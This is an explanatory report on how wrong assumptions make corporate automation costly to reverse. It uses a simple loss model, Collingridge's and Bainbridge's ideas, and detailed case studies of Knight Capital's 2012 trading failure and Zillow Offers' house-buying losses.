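# Corporate AI automation: cases where a failed assumption was costly to reverse

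## Why speed and scale make a wrong assumption expensive

Corporate AI automation is when firms use artificial intelligence to make decisions or do work that employees used to handle. For example, an insurer might use a model to approve small claims, or a shop might use a chatbot to answer customers. Some of these systems only produce an answer or a number, such as a price forecast, for a person to use. Others are AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps and can act on other systems. For instance, an agent can read a complaint, look up the order and issue the refund.

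Firms automate mainly to work faster, in larger volume and at lower cost. The speed and volume also make mistakes more expensive. An employee who misunderstands a rule gets some cases wrong until a colleague notices, but other employees probably apply the rule correctly. Software that applies the rule incorrectly does so in every case the rule covers, day and night, until somebody stops it. By then the firm may have signed contracts, dismissed the people who used to do the work, or built other systems that depend on the faulty one.

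### The terms

Governance is the set of rules, people and checks by which a firm decides what an automated system may do, watches it and stops it. Much of this work is finding load-bearing assumptions, which are beliefs about the system or its setting that, if false, make the automation lose money or do harm. An insurer whose model learned from last year's claims assumes that this year's claims look similar; if fraudsters have changed their methods, the model approves their claims. Under the method in Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, planners list the assumptions beneath a plan, pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, choose signposts that would show one of them failing, and prepare actions that keep it true or hedge against its failure. Listing the assumptions is hard. RAND (2002), the research institute behind the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions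 that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

When an assumption fails, detection time runs from the first wrong action until someone with the authority to act learns of it. Stopping time runs from then until the wrong actions stop. If the insurer's model starts paying bad claims on 1 March, the head of claims learns of it on 29 March, and the payments stop on 5 April, detection takes 28 days and stopping takes seven. Detection still takes 28 days if a clerk notices the bad payments on 3 March but tells nobody who can act.

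A reversal is a decision to withdraw or cut back an automation. The unwinding cost is what the firm then spends to undo or make good what happened before the stop, including rebuilding lost staff and skills. It depends heavily on fallback capacity, meaning the people, skills and older systems that could take the work back. Firms can limit their exposure beforehand with a staged rollout, which extends a system in steps that each depend on the results of the last. They can also use a stop threshold, a preset limit at which the system halts or a named person must halt it.

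### A simple model of the loss

One line of arithmetic ties these quantities together:

L = v × e × c × (D + S) + U

L is the total loss, v is the number of decisions a day, e is the share that are wrong, c is the average cost of a wrong decision, D and S are the detection and stopping times in days, and U is the unwinding cost.

Suppose the insurer's model decides 100 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs $500. The firm loses $1,000 a day, or $35,000 over 35 days, before the cost of reversing any decisions. If the firm then routes all its claims through the model, 10,000 a day, with the same error rate and cost per error, it loses $3.5 million over 35 days. To hold the loss to $35,000, it would have to detect and stop the fault within 0.35 of a day, or about eight hours. A fault that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have to end by about 2:30 a.m. on Saturday.

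Review does not speed up automatically when a system makes more decisions. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 a day finds an error every two and a half days on average, whether the system makes 100 decisions a day or 10,000. At $500 per error, the smaller system loses $2,500 in that time and the larger one loses $250,000. The reviewer also needs to see several errors before suspecting the assumption behind them, because a single error looks like bad luck.

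We can also use the formula to estimate the value of monitoring. Each day cut from D or S saves v × e × c, which is $1,000 in the small system and $100,000 in the large one. A $50,000 alarm therefore recovers its cost in the large system if it ends one such fault half a day sooner, but it cannot recover its cost from a single fault in the small system.

U can be far larger than these losses. Suppose ten people used to decide those 100 claims a day and the firm let them go. Finding and training ten replacements at, say, $30,000 each adds $300,000, more than eight times the loss on the claims. Even a slow, fairly accurate system can be very expensive to reverse if the firm has given up the means to return to its old process.

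The model is crude, and its simplifications mostly understate the firm's losses. It treats e and c as constants, but when an assumption fails, e can jump within a day from 2% to nearly every case in the affected category. These errors all go in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as the unrelated mistakes of many employees do. The cost of each error can also rise with volume, for instance when a firm's own purchases push up the price it pays. U tends to grow with D, because customers, contracts and other systems adapt to the automation while it runs.

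### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described that last difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 changing its design and use would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see them, but so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things as well.

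Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible", and did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. If a corrigible decision is a mistake, people discover it quickly and cheaply, it does little damage, and they can remove the damage quickly and at small expense. In the loss model, these conditions correspond very closely to a short D and S, a low daily loss and a low U.

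Some technologies are harder to correct than others. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the warning signs that Collingridge found in nuclear power, high-rise building and the space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Business software shows few of these signs, which may be why automation looks easy to undo on paper. The difficulty comes from the assets the software buys or the staff the firm no longer employs.

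Croy objects that the monitoring and spare options needed for corrigibility cost money, and if the future is as unknowable as Collingridge held, nobody can work out how much of them to buy. The mistakes may also turn out to be trivial or rare. When a problem is urgent or a market rewards the first to enter, Croy thinks a less flexible course can be equally reasonable or better. This objection is serious for the car of 1908, but a firm automating its claims desk is better placed because it knows v exactly, can usually estimate c, and can measure e on a few hundred cases before it commits to anything. Croy reaches a similar conclusion, that knowledge arrives by degrees and at least some of the options under development should be correctable.

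### What it is worth to be able to turn back

Economists have quantified this, originally for wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs will, in certain important cases, justify some restriction of that activity. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, gives a two-period version in which a planner can clear a forest for a mine now or wait. Clearing now brings an immediate net benefit B₀. In the next period the planner learns which of two states holds. In the bad state, which has probability p, cleared land brings a loss of K; in the good state it brings a gain.

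If the planner could undo the clearing, it would make sense to clear now whenever B₀ is above zero. If clearing is final, B₀ has to exceed p × K / (1 + r), where r is the discount rate. The gain in the good state is not a reason to clear early, because the planner can still clear the forest when that state occurs. This higher threshold is the option value of leaving the forest alone, and it applies even if the planner cares only about average outcomes.

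Suppose a firm faces the same choice as the planner. Full automation gains $10 million with probability 0.7 and loses $20 million with probability 0.3, so committing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = $1 million on average. A firm that compares only automating with not automating would therefore go ahead. But suppose a $1 million pilot would show whether automation will succeed. The firm could then automate only if the pilot succeeds, and otherwise lose only what it spent on the pilot. Running the pilot first is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = $6 million on average, minus any savings forgone while it runs, so it is better than committing at once as long as those forgone savings are below $5 million.

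The better choice depends on the chance of failure and the cost of backing out. If the chance of failure is 5% instead of 30%, committing at once and running the pilot are both worth 8.5, and below 5% the pilot costs more than it saves. If the chance of failure stays at 30% but backing out of a full rollout costs less than about 3.3 instead of 20, the firm does better to skip the pilot, automate, and retreat if it has to. A firm that can back out cheaply has less need for caution, but it gets into trouble if it skips the pilot because it wrongly believes that backing out will be cheap.

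The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that there is nothing to gain from delaying a decision if the delay cannot resolve what is unknown. The chapter also reports work by Bulte and colleagues (2002) on forests in Costa Rica, where option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. Similarly, if a firm has doubled its savings estimate through wishful thinking, that error matters more than the lack of a pilot.

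*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) also states the condition that what the planner learns must not depend on going ahead. This holds well enough for the paper's example, a wild relative of maize on a Mexican mountainside, which botanists can study without ploughing the mountain. It mostly fails for automation. A firm that waits may learn from other firms, but it learns about its own customers and records only by running the system on some of them. This is why the automation example uses a pilot rather than a delay. A real pilot reveals less than the imaginary one, because an assumption that fails only at full volume, or only in a falling market, can pass a small trial in a good year.

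### Bainbridge on lost skill

Reversing automation usually depends on people, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why those people may not be ready. The paper concerns process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

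When taking over from automation, an experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Skills decay without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic plant may now be an inexperienced operator. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators of manual plants would acquire by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift.

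Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault can no longer be controlled.

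In the loss model, an inattentive monitor lengthens D, an operator who must first work out what is happening lengthens S, and lost skill raises U, because the firm has to retrain or rehire before anyone can take the work back. The loss of skill may go unnoticed for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. This need for practice led Bainbridge to suggest, as perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

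It is partly an open question how far this carries over from control rooms to offices. The details about timing a valve do not, but recent work gives some support to the more general claim that people retain the knowledge they use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gathers studies of sustained AI use that document fading skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, but describes the evidence on agents as still emerging. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts a large collection of risk scenarios for workplace agents. In 1,420 of them, 17% of the total, workers stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. By contrast, 90.9% of financial losses came from scenarios in which the agent replaced the human altogether. Because these are scenarios rather than actual incidents, the figures don't show how often firms suffer either harm.

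The record suggests that a firm is unlikely to solve the problem by ordering a person to oversee the system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey by Green (2022) of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system seem safer than it is.

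### The cases and the evidence for them

The cases come from six firms: Knight Capital, an American trading firm; Zillow, whose Offers business bought houses; Klarna, the Swedish payments company; Commonwealth Bank of Australia; Ford; and Amazon. Each case has an identifiable assumption, a documented failure, and some evidence of how costly or easy the reversal was. Because the cases were chosen for their failures, they can show how losses arise but not how common such losses are.

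Knight Capital's system was conventional trading software, not AI. This report includes the case because it is the best-documented precedent for how speed makes a wrong assumption expensive. The loss model is the same whether a system learned its rules from data or a programmer wrote them.

The evidence varies in reliability. Regulators' findings are the strongest, because regulators can usually compel documents and testimony, although the wording of a settlement may be negotiated. Companies' own admissions come next. Companies seldom invent failures, but they do choose how to describe the cause, and a statement to investors carries legal risks that a remark in an interview does not. Allegations in court rank third, because they are one party's account until a court has tested them. Press reports of internal documents rank lowest. They may be closer to the events than the other sources, but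 outsiders generally cannot read the documents, the source chose which ones to pass on, and the company often disputes what they mean.

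## Knight Capital, 2012: 45 minutes of unintended trading

Knight Capital was a trading firm in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. For 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

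### Old code in the order router

The fault was in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS received one "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders until it had bought all 1,000. Without a running count of the shares already bought, it would have kept sending child orders indefinitely.

SMARS had once used a function called Power Peg, which relied on such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in SMARS so that another application could use it. After that, Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and because nobody was using it, the fault went unnoticed for seven years.

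In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was preparing a programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for the programme and meant it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had switched Power Peg on. A "yes" now sent the order to the new code on updated servers, but still started Power Peg on any server without the update.

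Knight installed the new code from 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring this. The staged rollout gave little protection because the exchange's programme had not opened yet, so Knight had no live orders of the new kind until the day all eight servers were supposed to be ready.

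### The morning of 1 August

The first orders for the new programme arrived before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m. one of Knight's internal systems began emailing a group of employees messages that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the faulty function, and the system had sent 97 of these emails by the 9:30 opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts or made anyone responsible for responding to them, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

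When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders in rapid succession regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as trading began, so most of the 45 minutes passed between noticing the problem and stopping it. Finding the cause took much longer because the position was accumulating in an account that also held positions from other sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and left its technology team to look for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market.

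In one attempted repair, staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained the fault, so reverting to it, often a sensible response to a bad update, caused orders reaching those seven servers to start Power Peg as well. It is unclear from the SEC's account whether staff tried anything else first.

The defective code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is almost 19,000 trades for each customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second. The settlement announcement (SEC, 2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement order itself refers to "millions" of orders and 4 million executions.

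### Why stopping the router did not end the cost

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. The average loss per trade was only about $115, so it was the number of trades that made the total ruinous.

Knight lost most of the money after the orders stopped, so the average loss per minute can mislead. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, which it still had to sell. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74 stocks, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them.

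Knight's own trading had made its positions expensive to unwind. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that the firm's buying pushed prices up, and that the losses appear to have come when it sold the overvalued shares back at lower prices. Its short positions would have lost money in the opposite way, with Knight selling at prices it had pushed down and buying back at higher ones. Overall, the firm lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion it had to unwind. It could not easily wait for better prices because the incident had also caused serious problems with its net capital, the financial cushion that regulators require a broker to keep.

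By the next day Knight had traded out of the whole position. Knight Capital Group (2012) first estimated its pre-tax loss at about $440 million, and the firm later raised this to $461.1 million.

An exchange can sometimes spare a firm this cost by cancelling mistaken trades. The TRADE, a financial news site, reported that the NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, so most of Knight's trades stood. A year later, new software at Goldman Sachs sent out thousands of mispriced options orders. According to a Reuters story that Better Markets reposted as *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013), two NYSE options platforms cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts traded there. The incidents differed in size and in the securities involved, but the cancellations left Goldman with much less to unwind.

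Knight survived only by giving up control. Its shares fell 32% on the day of the incident and 63% the day after. An investor group then put in $400 million. It received stock convertible into 73% of the company, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight lost $764.3 million in the third quarter, and the Associated Press (2012) reported that this included a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, one of those investors, to form KCG Holdings. City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) put the takeover price at $1.4 billion.

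### The failed assumption and the missing brake

Knight assumed that the dormant code was harmless and that the deployment was complete. If either assumption had been true, the disaster probably would not have happened. If Power Peg had still counted filled shares correctly, the eighth server would have filled its orders in an outdated way and stopped. There would have been no Power Peg code left to start if the technician had updated all eight servers. Knight could easily have checked both assumptions by running the old code in a test and looking at the eight servers.

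Once the assumption had failed, Knight needed something that could halt the orders without waiting for a diagnosis. Its main risk monitor, PMON, could not do this because it displayed positions only after trades had happened and had no connection to the software that entered orders. It produced no automatic alerts and depended entirely on people watching it. It did not display account limits, so viewers had to remember an account's limit to notice that the account had exceeded it. In heavy trading, as on that morning, its reports were also late and inaccurate.

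The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that pace they would have passed the limit in less than a second. If the limit had blocked further orders, the loss at the same 7% rate would have been around $140,000, plus whatever Knight lost on orders already on their way to the exchanges. A person watching PMON could not have reacted that fast, even with perfect information.

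Knight had automatic checks elsewhere. Several systems screened customer orders before they reached SMARS, but the 212 orders were valid, so these systems had no reason to reject them. A cap also kept an order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because Knight had received them before the opening for the opening auction.

### What the Market Access Rule required

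Knight was already under a legal duty to have a brake of this kind. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Brokers had to comply with its first provisions from July 2011 and with the rest from that November. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) calls for controls that reject orders, so a display that somebody has to watch does not satisfy it. The SEC found that Knight had breached the rule in six respects:

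| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take the firm past preset capital limits | No automatic link between firm-wide limits and order entry |
| Reject orders of the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates | No adequate check at the point where orders left SMARS |
| Maintain controls and procedures for the risks of market access | No adequate controls over new or unused code, and no guidance for responding to incidents |
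| Keep a written description of the controls | A description that was incomplete, and in places wrong, a year after the deadline |
| Review the controls at least once a year | Reviews that did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance every year | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply |

The SEC also found that Knight had broken the agency's short-selling rules by not labelling its accidental short sales as short and not arranging to borrow the shares.

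The finding about reviews helps to explain the others. When the rule came in, Knight's compliance department mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It concluded that Knight complied. This method is poorly suited to finding missing controls, though it can find broken ones.

Knight had also had a smaller accident that might have prompted a wider search. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, sent out quotes based on it on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders to the market.

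The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The fine was under 3% of the trading loss, so the prospect of it would have given Knight little extra reason to be careful. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, although *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, lists two earlier actions by exchanges.

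### The controls the SEC named

The SEC was unusually specific about what would have helped. It named four procedures that Knight lacked:

- a second person checking that the new code was on every server
- a system that brought the emailed error messages into Knight's monitoring
- a written protocol for retesting Power Peg after the change in 2005
- clear guidance on when technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market

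It also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, and for having no procedure to halt SMARS when its output became abnormal. The first two procedures could have prevented the incident with a few hours' work. The guidance on disconnecting would have been most useful once trading began, because staff could have followed it without understanding the fault.

Varma, in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post from the week of the settlement, accepts the findings about code but doubts some of the others. Varma considers the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 the most serious mistake and the missed server perhaps the least serious. The rule dates only from 2010, after the worst mistakes, and Varma suspects that the SEC padded its case because a $12 million fine for one technician's copying error would have looked awkward. Varma particularly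 objects to the finding that SMARS needed its own controls, since other software had already checked the orders, and compares a further check to requiring the customer's password again in every routine of a program.

The comparison doesn't fit this fault. Knight's 212 orders would have passed the same check however often it was repeated, because the error arose afterwards, when SMARS turned them into millions of others. Only a check on SMARS's output could have caught it. The point about dates is stronger, but from 2011 the rule also required Knight to review its controls, and a thorough review would have included checking what old code was still on the servers.

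### The rule since 2013

The core of the Market Access Rule is still in force. SEC staff published guidance on it in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which did not change the rule. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal a separate rule that protects investors from trades at worse prices than another exchange is displaying. The proposal would also make conforming amendments to provisions that refer to that separate rule, including the Market Access Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). Comments were due by 17 August 2026.

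The SEC has used the rule repeatedly since Knight. The closest parallel is its case against Goldman Sachs, which ended in a $7 million penalty (SEC, 2015). After Goldman introduced new trading software, a configuration error led the firm to send about 16,000 mispriced options orders in less than an hour.

Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million, slightly more than Knight, for trading controls that did almost nothing. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could be more than 60 times the normal daily volume. Merrill's errors disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, starting within months of Knight's collapse. The SEC also lists penalties of $2.44 million to $5 million against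 Latour Trading, Morgan Stanley and Wedbush.

Limits that are too loose remain a common problem. FINRA (2025), the brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds firms with unreasonable thresholds, firms that exempt certain types of order from their checks, and firms that cannot document their annual reviews. It recommends that firms regularly test whether their "hard" blocks, which stop an order outright, actually trigger. Many firms also use "soft" blocks, which hold an order until an employee releases it. FINRA recommends that a supervisor separately review the reasons for release.

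TD Securities had no adequate system for such reviews until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. Nasdaq Texas also found weaknesses in the firm's order checks from November 2021 to April 2026, and fined it $85,000.

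## Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2021: buying houses on a price forecast

Zillow owns the most visited property website in the United States. From 2018 to 2021 it also bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them through a business called Zillow Offers. Software valued each house and forecast its resale price a few months later. Zillow could not be sure that it had paid too much for a house until it resold it, and by then it had bought thousands more. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, saw their unwanted position growing as soon as trading began.

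### How Zillow priced a house

In 2006 Zillow began publishing free estimates of house prices, called Zestimates. It earned its money from advertising and from referring customers to estate agents, and by 2018 that business was growing more slowly. Two younger firms, Opendoor and Offerpad, were already using algorithms to make owners quick cash offers, a business known as iBuying. Zillow followed them in April 2018, starting in Phoenix and Las Vegas, and by the end of 2019 it was buying in 22 markets.

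Investors who later sued Zillow describe the pricing process in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). An owner who liked the Zestimate could ask for an offer. Zillow's pricing staff adjusted the estimate, and models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow's initial offer was the price at which it expected to resell the house. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the house, subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer. If Zillow expected to resell a house for $400,000 after $10,000 of repairs, it would have offered $390,000. An owner who accepted could choose to complete the sale in 7 to 90 days.

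This calculation depended on Zillow's key assumption that it could forecast prices three to six months ahead. A Zestimate is an estimate of what a house is worth today. Recent sales nearby are good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of what buyers will pay in four months.

Zillow's test of its offers was flawed because it relied on houses whose owners had refused them. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when these owners sold on the open market instead, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. But owners are more likely to refuse an offer if they can get more elsewhere. If the refused offers were about right on average, Zillow probably offered somewhat too much for the houses it bought and had to resell.

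That same month, Zillow was confident enough to begin using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted in *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022) that this removed the pricing expert from that step. In June 2021 Zillow introduced a new Zestimate based on a neural network, which it expected to increase the number of houses eligible for such offers by about 30%, from roughly 900,000.

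### A 2% margin and a delay of months

Zillow aimed to earn a fee on each transaction and sell related services such as mortgages, rather than profit from the resale itself. It therefore tried to keep its average result per house within a "guardrail" of plus or minus 200 basis points (2%), or $8,000 on a $400,000 house.

With margins this thin, the business needed to buy and sell many houses. When co-founder Rich Barton returned as chief executive in 2019, he set a goal of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years and 5,000 purchases a month. He told investors that Zillow was "racing to scale".

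At 5,000 houses a month, Zillow would have bought 15,000 to 30,000 houses before it could check its forecast against a resale price, assuming the first resale took three to six months. At $400,000 each, they would have cost $6 billion to $12 billion. If Zillow had raised its offers by 7%, it would have paid an extra $28,000 per house, three and a half times the guardrail's limit, or $420 million to $840 million in total.

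More data would not have solved this problem, because a firm has no resales to study until its houses are ready to sell. Once houses start selling, a firm buying 5,000 a month soon has 100 resales, which is enough to detect a large error in the overall forecast. Suppose individual forecasts typically miss by 8% in either direction and the misses are independent. The average of 100 resales then has a typical error of only 0.8%, so it would reveal that the whole forecast is 7% too high.

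Slow renovation delays the sale, which adds holding costs and means the price has to be forecast further ahead. Business Insider reported, in an article that the investors quote, that holding a house cost Zillow about $225 a day. At that rate, an unplanned delay of 36 days uses up the whole $8,000, even if the price forecast was perfect.

### Profits that were also forecasting errors

The first signs of trouble looked like good news. This table shows returns before interest on the houses Zillow resold in each period, many of them bought in an earlier period.

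| Quarter | Houses bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 1,789 | gain of 668 basis points |
| Q1 2021 | 1,856 | gain of 549 basis points |
| Q2 2021 | 3,805 | gain of 576 basis points |
| Q3 2021 | 9,680 | write-down of $304 million |
| Q4 2021 | about 8,600 | expected loss of 500 to 700 basis points |

For three quarters in a row, Zillow's gain was about three times the upper limit of its guardrail. Part of the gain came from lower costs, but house prices were also rising faster than its models predicted. Its offers were too low, so it made a large profit on the houses it bought while too many owners refused to sell.

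Zillow told investors that it was above the guardrail and treated the excess as a reason to bid more, which was reasonable if prices kept rising at the same pace. But the excess also showed that the forecast could be wrong by several percent, and it might be wrong by as much in the other direction when the market changed. A stop threshold would have limited purchases until Zillow understood the error. The guardrail did not limit them, and quarterly purchases rose fivefold between the first quarter and the third.

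The result then fell by about 1,200 basis points, from a gain of 576 in the second quarter to an expected loss of around 600 in the fourth. The drop was about six times the 200 points Zillow had allowed itself.

### What it cost to leave

Outside analysts noticed the overpayment before Zillow announced it. On 4 October 2021, analysts at RBC Capital Markets warned that listings around Phoenix suggested Zillow had overpaid for many houses. Two weeks later, Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog and limited capacity. On 31 October, analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many of its houses for less than it had paid. Zillow announced on 2 November that it would close the business.

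Zillow wrote down its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it later expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The write-down was about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought.

Zillow had already agreed to buy thousands of houses when it stopped signing new contracts, so the stop did not prevent those purchases. Purchase figures in the 2022 ruling imply that it bought about 8,600 houses in the fourth quarter, nearly as many as in the third. In the loss model, Zillow's stopping time extended well past the day it decided to stop. About 45% of the expected loss on houses came from purchases it had agreed to but not completed.

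Zillow also cut about a quarter of its workforce and expected the wind-down to take several quarters. That May, Barton had told investors he planned to add 2,000 people during the year, many of them for Zillow Offers. To get rid of the houses faster, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 of them to private equity investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the August 2024 order in *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington).

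The losses were larger than Knight's, but they did not threaten Zillow's survival because the company still had its original business to fall back on. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. Zillow's websites and advertising business made $130 million in the same period, and the company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments.

### Two accounts of the failure

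In the announcement, Barton blamed the housing market, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that expanding further would make Zillow's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. On his account, Zillow made a reasonable bet and stopped when it learned that nobody could forecast prices well enough to make the bet safe.

The investors allege that Zillow overrode its own forecast. According to them, the house-buying business was so far behind its purchase target in early 2021 that a senior vice president declared a "code red". Managers then began "Project Ketchup", named for catching up with Opendoor. Zillow allegedly added automatic increases, called "overlays", to the prices its algorithm and pricing staff had set. One overlay could add as much as 7%. The investors say that between about June and August 2021 the overlays raised offers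 by an average of 4% to 8% across all markets, or $16,000 to $32,000 on a $400,000 house.

They also allege that Zillow cut what it paid contractors and reduced the work it ordered on each house. Since Zillow subtracted repair costs from its offers, lower costs let it bid more. Contractors began to turn down its jobs as purchases were doubling, and unrenovated houses piled up. One former employee says a colleague asked Barton about the backlog at a company meeting in July or August, and that Barton replied that the plan to clear it might involve slowing or stopping purchases. If this is right, Barton, who had the authority to act, knew of the backlog at least seven weeks before Zillow stopped signing contracts.

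These allegations rest on press reports and five unnamed former employees, and no court has tested them at trial. In its defence, Zillow disputed what the overlays meant but did not deny using them. It argued that they were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models, and that it was responding to real demand in a competitive market. It also argued that investors could have worked out that it was using overlays, because it had told them it was "testing price elasticity in this hot housing market".

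Zillow disclosed that it had overpaid by 5 to 7% on average, and the court observed that the overlays had added about the same percentage. This suggests that the overlays caused the loss but doesn't prove it, because a forecast that was 6% too high would have produced the same figure. And without the overlays, many owners would have refused to sell, so Zillow would mostly have bought fewer houses rather than the same houses for less.

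The two accounts are more compatible than the lawsuit makes them seem. If a model predicts that houses will gain 2% before resale, but they gain 8% in spring, adding 6% to every offer corrects the error. If the gain then falls to 2% in autumn, the model is accurate again, but the firm overpays by 6% on every house until somebody removes the addition. Such an overlay is itself a forecast that the model's recent error will continue, and it may get much less scrutiny than the model. The investors quote a Wall Street Journal report that some Zillow employees complained about the prices and were told the model was working as intended.

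### The lawsuit and the settlement

The investors sued over what Zillow had told them about its purchases. In August 2021, Zillow attributed its record purchases to better pricing models and strong demand, without mentioning Project Ketchup. Its shares fell 32% over two days that November.

In December 2022 the court let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge must treat the allegations as true, so the ruling is not evidence for them. In August 2024 the court certified a class of people who had bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money, which allowed them to sue as a group. The court of appeals affirmed that decision in September 2025, as Real Estate News (2026) reported. The judge then set a trial for September 2027, according to Law360's case history, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October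 2026, as shown in the docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026).

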